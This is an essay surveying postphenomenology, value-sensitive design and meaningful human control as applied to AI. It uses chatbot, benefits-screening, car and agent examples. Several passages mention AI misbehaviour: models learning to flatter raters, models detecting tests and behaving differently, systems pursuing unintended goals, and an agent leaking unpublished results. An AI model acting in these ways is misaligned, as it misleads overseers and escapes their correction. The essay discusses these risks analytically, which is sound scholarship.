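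That is too little to support the claim. People also find meaning in a shuffled pack of tarot cards, even though shuffling is not interpretation. The argument would be stronger if it relied on how closely ChatGPT's answers follow the details of a question, since cards cannot follow them. Hongladarom and van der Vaeren also say that ChatGPT always converts pictures and sound into words for its internal processing. Models that accept images directly generally turn them into numbers without first describing them in words. The mistake matters because they worry that ChatGPT will encourage people to think that labels and categories alone can represent the world.

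Their other worry, that ChatGPT will entrench particular ways of phrasing things, does not depend on machine interpretation. A researcher could test it by comparing what people wrote before and after they began to use chatbots. The article's own plain-language summary is a small example of how machine phrasing spreads, since an AI system generated it and an author then checked and approved it.

Gerlek and Weydner-Volkmann (2025), in *Materiality and Machinic Embodiment*, noticed a different problem. Ihde always analysed material devices, but ChatGPT arrived on the phones and laptops that people already owned. They argue that the interface had changed, although the device had not. With earlier language-model apps, the user typed the beginning of a text and the app continued it, whereas ChatGPT presented the exchange as an online chat. Gerlek and Weydner-Volkmann call an interface "quasi-material"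 because, like the shape of a tool, it makes some uses easier than others. The chat interface encourages an alterity relation, in which the user treats the machine as a "quasi-other". People have spent years messaging other people, and they bring the same habits to the chatbot, including how they handle the keyboard.

This is the most useful of the chatbot studies, partly because it makes a prediction. If the interface matters as much as these philosophers think, people should behave differently towards the same model in a chat window than in a box that completes their sentences. Researchers in interface design could have thought of that experiment on their own, but the theory gave the philosophers a reason to examine the interface when most commentators were focused on the model.

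It also led them to overlook part of the explanation. They set the technical workings aside and considered only what appears on the screen. OpenAI had trained the model behind ChatGPT on sample dialogues and on people's ratings of its answers. Without such training, a model in the same window might respond to a question by adding more questions. The chat habit therefore comes from both the window and the training, and users cannot see the training.

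In *Synthetic Socio-Technical Systems*, Bisconti, McIntyre and Russo describe a change from interacting *through* technologies to interacting *with* them. Ihde would not have found that entirely new, since people already dealt with cash machines as quasi-others. But people confide in chatbots and not in cash machines, and the category of quasi-other does not by itself explain the difference.

### The writer's tools and the changing computer

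Word processors now contain language models that suggest and rewrite sentences. In *The Writer In-between*, Yaghoobian (2025) asks how this affects the relation between writers and their tools. His evidence is largely historical. Friedrich Nietzsche, who was losing his sight, began using a typewriter and remarked that writing tools work on our thoughts. A century later, Jacques Derrida found his Macintosh uncanny. It made text as fluid as speech, but it hummed and blinked as if it had a demon inside, and he called it a "strange whisperer". Yaghoobian concludes that the writer and the tool write together as a connected whole, and that taking part in it changes both. He calls this process "technogenetic becoming".

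The history supports his view that language models continue something old, but it does less to identify what is new. He holds that pens, typewriters and language models all shape the writer in return, but that alone gives a novelist no reason to prefer one to another. Ihde's remark about the slowness of the fountain pen is more modest but more useful to the novelist. A comparable remark about language models would describe, for instance, whether writers accept the first suggestion they are offered. Some researchers have studied readers instead. Hongladarom and van der Vaeren mention a study by Alexandra Farazouli of how ChatGPT has changed teachers' perception of texts written by students.

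Stefania Matei, another contributor to the journal's collection, examined how language models affect memory. The collection's editor, Mykhailov (2025), summarises her study in *Editorial for the Topical Collection “Postphenomenology in the Age of AI”*. An encyclopaedia gives every reader the same account of a historical event, whereas a chatbot may adapt its account to the user's earlier conversations. Two people who ask about the same war could then remember different things about it without knowing that their accounts differed. Comparisons with older media are familiar in mediation theory, and this one is useful because the difference is easy to miss within a single conversation.

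*Co-Disclosing the Computer* (Rost, 2026) considers a computer with no fixed programs. In one invented example, a user types "To Stephanie" on a blank screen. A language model takes this as the start of a message and creates an email form. When the user mentions the shop, the model offers to insert a shopping list that the user and Stephanie share. In another example, a user sketches a garden, and a slider appears for viewing it in different seasons. When the user draws a pond, a question about filtration appears. At each step the model writes new software, the computer runs it, and the user responds to the result.

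Rost calls this "co-disclosure", meaning that what the computer *is* gets settled in the course of using it. Ihde's multistability presupposes one object with several uses, but in the garden example the object changes as well. Ihde's schemes also have a single place for technology, and Rost argues that they need two, one for the model that interprets and one for the computer that it keeps rebuilding. He acknowledges that computer scientists had long worked on software that users could reshape, but the theory helped to identify a real difference, since those scientists generally assumed that the users would do the reshaping.

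People usually learn what a program can do from manuals, colleagues and other users' complaints. If everyone's email form is different and lasts for an afternoon, nobody else can point out that a button is missing. Rost's friendly examples do not bring out this practical consequence. He names responsibility and the opacity of such systems as concerns, but his paper is conceptual, and observing people using this kind of computer would better show how serious those concerns are.

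Mykhailov conceded in the same editorial that postphenomenologists still lack a systematic approach to AI. These studies propose several new relations and kinds of agent, and it is often unclear whether two of the new terms are competing descriptions or mean the same thing.

### Whose intentionality?

Generative models, which produce new text or images, led some postphenomenologists to ask whether a device can have a technological intentionality that comes from neither its makers nor its users.

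Mykhailov and Liberati argue in *Back to the technologies themselves* (2023) that technologies have a "pole of action" of their own. They draw on Husserl's idea of passive synthesis, according to which objects take shape in experience without any deliberate act by the perceiver. Devices likewise connect to other devices without their users doing anything. A phone, for example, may join a network and collect messages while its owner is asleep. But Husserl was writing about objects in general. If his idea gives the phone a pole of action, it seems to give one to a table too, and then it cannot explain what is special about generative AI.

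The philosopher Deborah Johnson had defended a more restrictive view in 2006, as discussed in Redaelli's *Dall'intenzionalità alla preterintenzionalità* ("From intentionality to preterintentionality", 2024). Johnson accepted that a computer system has a kind of intentionality, but identified it with the system's function, its capacity to turn inputs into behaviour. On her account, designers build their intentions into the system, and users set it going with theirs. When a system that learns does something nobody foresaw, Johnson holds that it still learned in the way people programmed it to, and that the designers and users have simply engaged in risky behaviour.

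Roberto Redaelli, a philosopher in Milan, thinks this makes the machine too much an extension of its makers. His example is a generative adversarial network, in which one part produces images, another is trained to distinguish them from real ones, and both improve as they compete. The programmers cannot know what the final images will look like, and they don't want to if they are after original pictures. They therefore aimed for a gap between what they had in mind and what the network produces, and Redaelli denies that "risky behaviour" is the right description of it.

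Johnson could agree with nearly all of this. People who make dice also aim at results they cannot predict, and nobody thinks dice have intentionality. An image generator differs from dice because its pictures correspond to the request and its training images, but Johnson's notion of function already covers that difference.

In *Composite Intentionality and Responsibility for an Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Redaelli (2022) applied Verbeek's composite intentionality to AI, although he saw problems with the terminology. By 2024 he had come to think that the whole vocabulary could lead people to think machines intend their actions as humans do. He proposed calling generative systems *preter-intentional*, or "beyond intention". In Italian criminal law, a killing is preterintentional when someone means only to hurt the victim. Redaelli uses the word differently. He means that a model's behaviour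 incorporates human intentions and also exceeds them, and he denies that this is merely an unintended consequence. "Preter-intentionality" is a better description than "pole of action", though it may well mislead the same readers as "intentionality", since it contains that word.

Redaelli (2025), in *Intentionality gap and preter-intentionality in generative artificial intelligence*, also describes a practical problem called the "intentionality gap". As systems become more autonomous, it is harder to hold people responsible for what the systems do. As the systems' reasoning becomes harder to reconstruct, investigators cannot easily trace a result back to what developers or users wanted. Both difficulties are real, but neither requires the machine to have an intentionality of its own, and investigators face similar difficulties when a bridge built by a hundred subcontractors collapses.

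This dispute could hardly have arisen outside the phenomenological tradition, and it reflects poorly on that tradition. Johnson and Redaelli agree that computers lack human intentions and that learned systems surprise their makers. They differ over how much of a machine's behaviour we should describe as an extension of ours, and it is hard to think of an experiment that would show which of them is right. The answer may affect whom people are inclined to blame, but it would not help a developer predict what a given model will do.

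### Asking a chatbot about a symptom

Gerlek and Weydner-Volkmann summarise an earlier study by Laaksoharju and colleagues (2023) that applied all four of Ihde's relations to chatbots. Laaksoharju and colleagues also asked ChatGPT and Bing AI which relation they had with their users, and both leaned towards the hermeneutic one. Those answers provide little information about the users. An imagined patient is a more instructive example, because he can pass through all four relations in one evening.

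Suppose a man has recently started taking tablets for high blood pressure and feels dizzy when he stands up. He dictates a rambling account into his phone and asks a chatbot to turn it into a short message to his doctor. This is an embodiment relation, because his attention is on the doctor and he writes through the chatbot as he would through a pen. But the chatbot may leave out the time he fainted last year, because he mentioned it only in passing. He would be less likely to notice this omission than a smudge on his glasses, because the message would still read fluently.

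While he waits for a reply, he asks the chatbot what might be causing the dizziness and reads the answer as information about his body. The relation is now hermeneutic, as with a thermometer. But while a thermometer responds to the patient's temperature, the chatbot responds to his description, using what it learned from texts about other people and without any measurement of his blood pressure. In Verbeek's notation for composite intentionality, I→(technology→world), the second arrow leads to written accounts of illness and reaches this man only through what he tells the chatbot. If he forgets to mention another medicine he takes, the answer may be good advice only for patients who do not take it.

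Then he writes back to ask whether he should be worried. He is now in an alterity relation and starts to show the habits that Gerlek and Weydner-Volkmann describe. He explains himself, says thank you and perhaps admits that he has been skipping doses, which he was too embarrassed to tell the doctor. That could improve the advice. He can also keep asking until he gets a reassuring answer, which he could not do with a printed leaflet.

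The patient may already be in a background relation with a language model without knowing it. If the doctor's practice uses one to sort incoming messages by urgency, his shortened message, which leaves out the fainting, has gone to the bottom of the list. A person can hear an air conditioner by listening for it, but the patient has no similar way to notice the sorting. The horizonal relation of Benjamin and colleagues therefore fits this case better than Ihde's original category of background relations.

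A doctor who watched patients use chatbots could discover each of these problems without knowing Ihde's theory. Recognizing privacy risks and factual errors, two of the most obvious dangers, doesn't require theory either. The four relations are useful as a checklist for people who evaluate medical chatbots. An evaluation that grades a chatbot's answers to medical questions covers the hermeneutic relation but may miss the other three, even though the omission in the first message could do this patient more harm than anything the chatbot said later.

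The chatbot also gives him a decision to make, as the scan did for the parents in Verbeek's example. Before, he would have waited for the doctor, but now he has a plausible explanation that involves the tablets and must decide whether to keep taking them tonight. Mediation theory can describe how he came to face that choice, but it can't establish whether patients in his position choose better or worse than those who only have the leaflet.

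## Designing values into AI systems

Mediation theory describes how a technology affects people once they use it. But engineers had decided how the practice's software would sort the dizzy patient's message before he wrote to his doctor. Batya Friedman's value-sensitive design is a method for making such decisions. Friedman, Hendry and Borning (2017), in *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods*, date its beginnings to the mid-1990s. The Delft philosophers worked out how to turn a moral value into something an engineer can build.

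### Friedman's three investigations

In *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, Friedman, Kahn and Borning define a value broadly as whatever a person or group considers important in life. Their examples include friendship, clean air and morning tea. Teams that follow their method move back and forth between conceptual, empirical and technical investigations.

In a conceptual investigation, the team works out whom the design will affect, which values are at stake and what those values mean. It has to consider both users and indirect stakeholders, the people a system affects even though they never use it. An empirical investigation studies these people through interviews, surveys or experiments, and may compare what they say with what they do. A technical investigation studies the technology itself. For instance, some office video systems blur the picture, which gives workers more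 privacy but makes it harder for colleagues to see who is there.

An early project on web browsers used all three. It dealt with cookies, small files that websites store on a visitor's computer, often to recognise the visitor later. Friedman and her collaborators began with a conceptual analysis of informed consent. A website must disclose the likely benefits and harms, and the user must understand them, be competent to decide, choose freely and have a clear opportunity to refuse. They then examined how Netscape Navigator and Internet Explorer had changed between 1995 and 1999. By the end of that period the browsers offered more options, but they still accepted every cookie by default and did not explain what harm a cookie might do. The researchers therefore redesigned the Mozilla browser, adding a sidebar that listed each cookie as it arrived, in red if it came from a third party and in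 green otherwise.

Evaluations during this work showed that consent also requires minimal distraction, a condition the conceptual analysis had missed. If a browser interrupts people too often, they stop reading and accept or refuse by rote, as many people do with the consent banners on today's websites.

### What Delft added

Brey (2009) classed value-sensitive design as an approach within computer science, not ethics. Friedman's broad definition of a value leaves a moral question open, because people can consider bad things important. In *Design for values*, Van de Poel (2024) gives the example of people who find it important to treat others differently because of their race or gender. He concludes that designers should ask stakeholders about their values but not accept the answers without question, and that they have to find out which values there is good reason to pursue. He uses "design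 for values" as an umbrella term for Friedman's method and related methods, and he and Jeroen van den Hoven also used the name for the approach they developed at Delft.

An engineer who learns that privacy matters still does not know what to store in a database. Van de Poel's *values hierarchy*, published in 2013, connects values to designs through three levels. Values are at the top, and below them are norms, which specify what respecting a value requires in a particular setting. At the bottom are design requirements, which engineers can build and check. A team can work down from a value, or work up from an existing requirement by asking what it is for. Two competent teams may arrive at different requirements from the same value, because the steps are not logical deductions.

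What a system must do to respect a value depends on what the design team takes that value to mean. Van de Poel discusses a health app. If privacy means secrecy, the app should collect as little information as possible. If it means control over one's own information, the app needs a screen where users decide who sees what. A third conception, *contextual integrity*, holds that information should go only where people would find it appropriate, so medical data may go to a doctor but not to an employer. Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven (2023) write in *Design for values and conceptual engineering* that people often overlook how different conceptions of a value lead to different requirements. On the website of Delft Design for Values (2018), an institute at the university, one contributor praised the 2013 paper on the hierarchy but thought it had undervalued the step of deciding what a value means.

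### A model that screens benefit claims

Suppose a city wants a model that predicts which benefit claims contain errors, so that investigators know which to check. *Mapping value sensitive design onto AI for social good principles* (Umbrello and van de Poel, 2021) uses a similar imaginary case, a tax department's fraud detector. The city's designers might draw up the following hierarchy, with illustrative figures.

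| Value | Norm | Design requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Honest claimants run the same risk of investigation whatever their ethnic origin | The share of correct claims that the model flags differs by at most 2 percentage points between ethnic groups |
| Privacy | The city holds no sensitive data that it does not need to decide a claim | The database contains no record of ethnic origin |
| Good use of public money | Investigators spend their time where errors are likely | At least 3 in 10 flagged claims contain an error |
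| Explicability | Claimants can contest an investigation | The model gives the caseworker its main reasons for each flag |

Each row is reasonable, but the requirements for fairness and privacy conflict. Imagine 10,000 correct claims, 9,000 from the majority population and 1,000 from a minority. The model flags 900 of the majority's claims and 200 of the minority's, which is 10 per cent and 20 per cent respectively. A city with no record of ethnic origin can see only that the model flagged 11 per cent of all correct claims, so it cannot tell that it has broken its own fairness rule. Keeping ethnic origin out of the model does not guarantee fairness either, because a postcode can stand in for it, as Umbrello and van de Poel point out.

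Van de Poel lists four strategies for conflicts between values. Designers can optimise, which means putting both values on a common scale, but the city would then have to say how much privacy a percentage point of fairness is worth. They can set a minimum for each value and accept any design that meets every minimum, but no design will do so here as long as the minimum for privacy is that no records exist. They can specify one of the values differently. If the city understands privacy as contextual integrity, a national statistics office could hold the records of ethnic origin, compare them with the model's flags and send back only the totals for each group. Finally, they can look for an innovation that removes the conflict, such as an encryption technique that lets the two offices compare their data without either seeing the other's.

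The statistics office looks like the best answer, though some claimants may not want any public body to hold such records. The hierarchy exposed the conflict before anyone built the model. To resolve it, the designers needed a view about what privacy is for, which the hierarchy does not provide.

### How a system can lose a value

Including a value in the requirements does not guarantee that the system will achieve it. In 2020 Van de Poel distinguished intended, embodied and realised values, which helps to identify where the failure occurs. *Intended* values are what the designers aim at, and *realised* values are what results when people use the system. A system *embodies* a value if its designers made it for that value and if, because of their design, proper use of the system promotes or respects it. A sea dike embodies safety. A badly designed pacemaker does not embody well-being, although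 its makers intended it to. A bread knife can be used to kill, but it does not embody killing, because nobody designed it for that.

The city's caseworkers might treat every flag as proof of fraud and immediately stop people's payments. This would be unfair even if the model embodied fairness when used as instructed. The city should then start with the caseworkers, because a new model would not change how they respond to a flag.

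Van de Poel regards an AI system as more than its model. A traditional *sociotechnical system* consists of technical artefacts, people and institutions (the rules people follow). An AI system also contains artificial agents and what he calls technical norms, the rules in computer code that regulate those agents. The city's system thus includes its computers, its caseworkers, the law on benefits, the model, and perhaps a piece of code that blocks any change to a payment until a caseworker approves it. The whole system can embody fairness even if some components do not, provided it produces fair results because of the components people designed for fairness. Van de Poel thought researchers were focusing too much on building ethics into artificial agents and neglecting the rest of the system. The city may find it easier to write the blocking code than to make the model fair.

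Because artificial agents adapt, they can also "disembody" a value, Van de Poel's term for changing so that they no longer serve it. Suppose the city retrains its model every year on the results of investigations. The north and the south of the city each produce 10,000 claims, 5 per cent of which contain errors. One year, because of a staff shortage in the north, investigators check only 1,000 claims there, against 2,000 in the south. They find 50 errors in the north and 100 in the south. If the city labels every unchecked claim as correct in the training data, the south appears to make twice as many errors. The new model flags more southern claims, investigators find still more errors there, and the next round of training may widen the gap. Removing postcodes would not prevent this, because rents and types of housing also reveal where people live. If the minority lives mainly in the south,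 the model is no longer fair, even though nobody wrote an unfair rule.

Correcting the data would repair the model but would not bring back the missing staff. *Algorithmic bias and the Value Sensitive Design approach* concludes more broadly that people have a duty to address the social origins of bias as well as correct software.

Van de Poel's definition works less well for values that a system acquires. He discusses a recommender system that keeps trapping its users in filter bubbles. By his definition, the system does not embody anything bad, because its designers never wanted that effect. He replies that designers who learn of such an effect acquire a duty to design against it, and that a system which still has it fails to embody a good value. This lets him avoid saying that a bread knife embodies a bad value. But a misaligned AI system may pursue a goal that came from its training and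 that no one intended. Van de Poel accepts that artificial agents can pick up bad values from their surroundings, yet in his terms an engineer can only record that a good value is missing, when the engineer also needs to know what the system is pursuing instead.

His practical advice does not depend on the definition. He recommended continually monitoring and redesigning AI systems, preventing them from changing some of the technical norms, and designing them so that they can remain under meaningful human control, a condition Van den Hoven had helped to define.

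### The revision for machine learning

Umbrello and van de Poel built the method's 2021 revision on this analysis. They argue that bias in a learned system can be emergent, meaning nobody intended or foresaw it, and opaque, meaning people may not find it by inspecting the model. They thought Friedman's list of thirteen values for information systems, which includes privacy, freedom from bias, courtesy and calmness, was no longer enough. They began instead with four principles from a European Union expert group: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability.

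To connect these principles to engineering, they placed seven norms from earlier work on "AI for social good" in the middle of the hierarchy. One is that developers should state requirements that a test could show the system doesn't meet, and introduce the system in small steps. Others concern privacy, explanations suited to their audience, and safeguards against people who learn which inputs produce the result they want.

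They also separated the values a design should promote from those it must respect. They drew the first kind from the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, such as good health. Promoted values usually become criteria for designers to meet as far as possible, while respected values become constraints. In the benefits example, the city would catch as many errors as it could while keeping the gap between ethnic groups within two percentage points, and no number of extra errors caught could justify a wider gap. The distinction settles some trade-offs in advance, but not the one between fairness and privacy, since both are constraints.

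Their last change extends design over the whole life of a system. A team analyses the context, identifies values, formulates requirements and builds prototypes, then repeats these phases as new effects of the system emerge. Trials should grow from very small to large, much as drug trials do.

Umbrello and van de Poel illustrated the method with Corona-Datenspende, an app that the German public health institute introduced in April 2020. They applied the method after the fact, so the example can't show whether it would have led to a better app. Although the method starts with an analysis of context, they mistakenly call Corona-Datenspende a contact-tracing app. By their own description, it collected data such as heart rate and sleep to map possible infections by postcode. Some of the dangers they discuss, such as people turning off their phones to conceal their contacts, belong to contact tracing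 instead.

The extension to the whole life of a system is the most useful change, because it allows for failures that nobody can predict. It relies on people noticing a failure while it is still small and being able to withdraw the system. A city, for example, can switch off its model and return to checking claims at random. People who lost control of a system could not do this, and the four phases include no instructions for that situation.

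### Umbrello's proposals for AI safety and coordination

Steven Umbrello had already tried to interest AI safety researchers in value-sensitive design. *A Value-Sensitive Design Approach to Intelligent Agents* (2018), a chapter he wrote with Angelo Frank De Bellis for a volume on AI safety, warns of catastrophic events and cites work on alignment. It recommends testing agents in safe, controlled environments that imitate real situations. Its examples are more ordinary than the catastrophes it warns of, such as a care robot that asks an elderly person's permission for every small task and becomes more of a nuisance than a help. Umbrello and De Bellis concede that the method might prove "less-than-optimal", but consider it a good framework to start from.

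A year later, Umbrello (2019), in *Beneficial Artificial Intelligence Coordination by Means of a Value Sensitive Design Approach*, proposed using value sensitive design to bring together companies, governments, academics and campaigners. He studied the 223 written submissions and 57 oral testimonies given to a House of Lords committee on AI in 2017 and 2018. He noted the values that witnesses stated outright and inferred others from their technical recommendations. Of the twelve values he identified, transparency had the widest support, with 146 submissions, followed by control with 141. His text ranks data privacy third, but his table gives it only 33 submissions, against 121 for security.

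Umbrello suggests that a committee of this kind acknowledge the values its witnesses share, consult groups it has left out, look for overlap and derive design requirements from the result. This is a workable way to prepare a discussion, but it leaves open who should convene the parties, who decides when transparency conflicts with security, and why a company would keep to the requirements if a rival gained by ignoring them. Researchers who fear a race to build dangerous systems see this last problem as the main obstacle to coordination.

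A count of submissions can also exaggerate agreement. Two groups may both favour transparency but want different things. Umbrello quotes a law professor who distinguished explaining in advance how a system will decide from finding out afterwards by testing it. "Control" is even more ambiguous, because Umbrello does not define it and it could mean people's control over their data or operators' control over a machine. He acknowledges that the witnesses were experts rather than a representative sample of the people AI affects, and that he left out the technical investigations the method requires. He also explicitly set aside superintelligence and risk scenarios in order to influence existing and near-future systems. His proposal is therefore about beneficial AI in general and offers little on the coordination that advanced AI might require.

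### Comparison with alignment training

Companies that build language models also try to give them values during alignment. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes alignment with a person's instructions, intentions, preferences or interests from alignment with values. The two can conflict, as when someone asks a chatbot for a dangerously strict diet. Gabriel also divides the problem into a normative part, which values to encode, and a technical part, how to encode them so that the system reliably acts on them. Value-sensitive design can help more with the normative part.

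In a common form of alignment training, people compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to produce answers like the ones they preferred. Some developers also write down principles and have a model judge answers by them. The developer therefore chooses the values through the principles it writes, the raters it hires and the guidelines it gives them. The procedure does not require it to consult indirect stakeholders, such as a teacher marking essays that a chatbot wrote, or the subject of a malicious story that someone else requests. A developer following Friedman's method would look for these people.

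The values also enter the system differently. When the city decides to keep no record of ethnic origin, an engineer can delete a column from a database, but nobody can install honesty in a language model that way. Trainers reward answers that seem honest to the raters, and if the raters enjoy hearing that they are right, the model may learn to flatter. In Van de Poel's terms, honesty is then an intended value that the model does not embody. A values hierarchy could improve the raters' guidelines, for example by settling whether honesty means volunteering bad news, but the developer could not use it to check whether the model has learned honesty or flattery. Umbrello admitted that value-sensitive design provides no clear way of embedding values in a design.

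A language model's learned parameters usually stay fixed after release, so the model is unlikely to lose a value through use, the way the city's model lost one through yearly retraining. But the developer's next round of training may weaken a value that an earlier round established.

Van de Poel would test a design by having people use a prototype according to its *use plan*, the designers' account of its proper use, and checking whether the intended value results. He would also try unexpected uses. Proper use is fairly clear for a dike or a benefits model, but people use the same chatbot to do homework, write computer code and talk about a bereavement. If nobody can say what its proper use is, its values can't be identified this way either. Developers test their models with large sets of questions and by having people try to provoke bad behaviour. These tests cover far more situations than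 a field trial could, but they reveal little about how a chatbot affects a school over a year, which a field trial might show. Both kinds of test are less informative if a model can detect that it is being tested and behaves differently as a result.

Even for government systems with a narrow purpose, there is no settled way to test for values. In *Developing Public Values Based AI Systems Using Value Sensitive Design*, Slingerland, Ongena and van Steenbergen ask how developers can implement public values in such systems and validate that those values are present.

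### Whose values count

Critics of value-sensitive design rightly point out that it has no rule for deciding whose values count. Some designers start from a list, and others prefer to ask stakeholders. Umbrello and van de Poel admit that a list may omit what matters in a particular place, while a consultation may miss people nobody thought to invite. Moral philosophy does not provide the rule either. *Eliciting Values for Technology Design with Moral Philosophy* (2022) concludes that different ethical theories encourage different perspectives on a technology, and recommends drawing on several. Designers who do so are likely to find more values, but they will still have to decide which take priority.

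In one of the method's procedures, designers include features that most stakeholders want and avoid any that some of them strongly oppose. This protects minorities, but it also lets a determined group block a reasonable design. Stakeholders can also negotiate, though Van de Poel warns that a compromise may reflect the wishes of the powerful and neglect marginalised people and future generations. He also describes deliberation aimed at what the political philosopher John Rawls called an *overlapping consensus*, in which people accept the same arrangement for different reasons. For example, the city could require investigators to choose a fixed share of their checks at random. A claimants' association might support this because it exposes everyone to the same risk, and the finance department because it gives a reliable estimate of how common errors are. The random checks would also supply the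 data needed to stop the model from drifting against the south.

The parties may never agree on how large a gap between ethnic groups to tolerate. In a democracy, the city council, parliament or a court can decide that, and a design method should not override their decision. The method can require the city to write down its limit of two percentage points, and claimants can challenge that limit if the city publishes it. The objection is therefore not very damaging when a public body uses the method.

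The objection that value-sensitive design has no rule for deciding whose values count is especially strong against a company whose language model people use all over the world. No parliament represents everyone the model affects, and the company can consult whomever it likes and call the result value-sensitive. Alignment training has the same weakness. Averaging the preferences of thousands of raters doesn't settle whose values count, because the company chooses the raters.

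## Keeping human control over systems that learn

A developer who gives an AI system the wrong values can correct the mistake only while still in control of the system. Van de Poel therefore wanted AI systems to remain under meaningful human control, and two of his colleagues at Delft had tried to define exactly what that requires. Their work is the closest the Dutch school comes to the *control problem* in AI safety, the problem of how people can keep directing and correcting machines that may become more capable than they are.

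### A phrase from the weapons debate

The phrase *meaningful human control* comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention after launch. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, report three objections to such weapons. The weapons may be unable to tell a fighter from a civilian. Some critics think it is wrong in principle to let a machine decide whether a person lives. And if a weapon kills the wrong people, it may be impossible to hold anyone responsible, which philosophers call a *responsibility gap*. Campaigners proposed that humans should keep meaningful control over the use of force. The principle won wide support, although nobody had a detailed theory of what it meant.

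The presence of a human being is not enough, since someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on controls very little. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven looked for something better in John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. On that theory, people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. A man with a severe fear of open spaces may see that he ought to help someone in the street and still be unable to go out. A victim of brainwashing may respond to reasons, but to somebody else's. The two philosophers extended this account from a single mind to a whole system of people and machines, and arrived at two necessary conditions:

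- *Tracking*: the system demonstrably and verifiably responds to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances.
- *Tracing*: at least one person who helps to design or use the system is in a position to understand what it can do, and to understand that others may justifiably hold them to account for its effects.

They took the term "tracking" from the philosopher Robert Nozick. A thermometer tracks the temperature because its reading would be different if the temperature were different. One of their examples of failure is a program that learned to distinguish photographs of wolves from those of huskies. It did well only because most of the wolves had been photographed in snow, and it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

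A system can meet both conditions and still be used wrongly. A commander who knowingly uses a crude weapon for an unlawful attack has control of it, which is why the commander is guilty. The conditions also don't require a human to approve each attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven thought that the weapons of their day would not be under meaningful control if they started attacks unsupervised on a modern battlefield, but left open whether future weapons could be.

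Researchers in the Netherlands also used the phrase "meaningful human control" to call for a ban on autonomous weapons. Their undated open letter, *Ondertekenaars open brief van wetenschappers over autonome wapens* ("Signatories of the open letter from scientists on autonomous weapons"), urges the Dutch government to help prohibit weapons that attack without such control, and to promise never to develop, acquire or use them. It warns of easier wars, rapid escalation and a costly arms race. The 177 signatories include Lambèr Royakkers, an ethicist at Eindhoven, and Giulio Mecacci and Arkady Zgonnikov, who both worked on the Delft concept. Santoni de Sio, Van den Hoven and Van de Poel are not on the list, though they may simply not have been asked to sign. A ban of this kind needs a definition like theirs, but a government that accepted the 2018 account could argue that a highly autonomous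 weapon was under meaningful human control and therefore legal.

### A car that needs watching

*Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) describes a car that can complete a whole trip by itself in normal conditions. The driver may let go of the wheel but must keep watching the road and take over when the car sounds an alarm. The car does not check whether the driver is watching. Its manufacturer's advertising emphasises how much it can do alone.

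Suppose the driver has studied the car's limits and knows that it is bad at noticing small children between parked cars. She also accepts that people will blame her if it hits one. She lets it drive along a residential street at 50 kilometres an hour and watches closely. A child steps out, the car keeps its speed, and it travels 14 metres in the second she needs to realise that it is not going to brake. Tracing holds, since she understands both the car and her own responsibility, but tracking fails because the child was a reason to brake and the car and its driver did not respond to that reason in time.

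Now suppose a better car brakes for children, gives cyclists room and obeys the traffic rules on every road its owner uses. She believes the advertising, reads her messages while the car drives and assumes that any accident would be the manufacturer's responsibility. The engineers know that roadworks confuse the car, but they consider that the driver's responsibility because they told her to supervise. Tracking holds on her usual roads, but tracing fails because nobody both understands the car and feels answerable for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same gap between programmers and military commanders. On their account, the car is not under meaningful human control even on trips when nothing goes wrong.

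Their definition of tracing is weaker than their argument for it. It requires only that someone be *in a position to* understand, and a manufacturer might claim to meet that requirement with a warning deep in the manual. Yet when they discuss commanders, they say that control may fail if people do not regard the weapon's actions as their own. They also want designers to find out whether drivers are able and motivated to supervise. This stricter version is more useful, because few people can watch a road attentively for two hours with nothing to do.

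The definition of tracking leaves open whose reasons count. A car that ignores its owner's wish to speed is still responding to the reasons behind the traffic rules. In *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (2019), Mecacci and Santoni de Sio tried to make the tracking condition precise enough for cars that switch between human and automatic driving. They distinguished immediate reasons, such as the need to brake now, from more distant ones, such as the driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly (as explained by Baum, Kiener and colleagues in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, 2026). A car can merge and brake faultlessly and still drive in a way that does not fit that plan.

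*Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* argues that a system has to track normative reasons, the considerations that really count for or against an action. Tracking what the person in charge wants would then not be enough, so the commander's unlawful weapon would presumably fail the condition. Control would better guarantee decent behaviour, but it would no longer explain why the commander is guilty.

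### Properties that engineers can test

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, a Delft team of engineers, designers and philosophers, tried to turn the two conditions into four properties that engineers can work with. First, a system should have an explicit *moral operational design domain*, which states where it ought to operate as well as where it can. A car may be able to drive past a school at closing time, but its makers may decide that it should not. Second, the car and the driver need compatible pictures of the situation, especially of which one is in control, since otherwise each may be relying on the other. Third, a person's responsibility should not exceed their authority over the system, and their authority should not exceed their ability. Fourth, records should link what the system does to the human decisions behind it, and the people who made those decisions should have known that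 they were responsible.

The rule about ability would make the most difference in practice. The driver has the authority to brake at any moment, but if hours of watching have dulled her attention, she lacks the ability. The manufacturer then cannot fairly leave all the responsibility with her. Researchers can measure how long drivers in a simulator take to regain control after an alarm, and an auditor can check whether the records exist. It is harder to test whether a system stays inside the moral domain. The team say this is "not a binary check", because people disagree about morality and engineers cannot put all the relevant considerations into numbers.

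The team arrived at the properties through internal discussion and illustrated them with two invented cases, the car and a program that scores video interviews with job applicants. This makes the properties plausible but does not show that they prevent accidents. The concept still needed work years later, when Suryana (2026) wrote a Delft dissertation on it, *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*.

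AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, are harder to watch than a car. Baum and colleagues imagine one that handles dozens of messages an hour for the head of a research group. She saves no time if she approves every reply, but if she only reviews the overall pattern every few weeks, she may learn too late that it has sent unpublished results to a journalist. They recommend that she write down in advance the rules and values the agent must follow and when it must stop and ask her, then inspect its records and justifications afterwards and revise the rules. A human secretary would pick up much of this through training and conversation, but the group head has to spell it out for an agent, with no guarantee that explaining a mistake will change its behaviour.

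### Society as a laboratory

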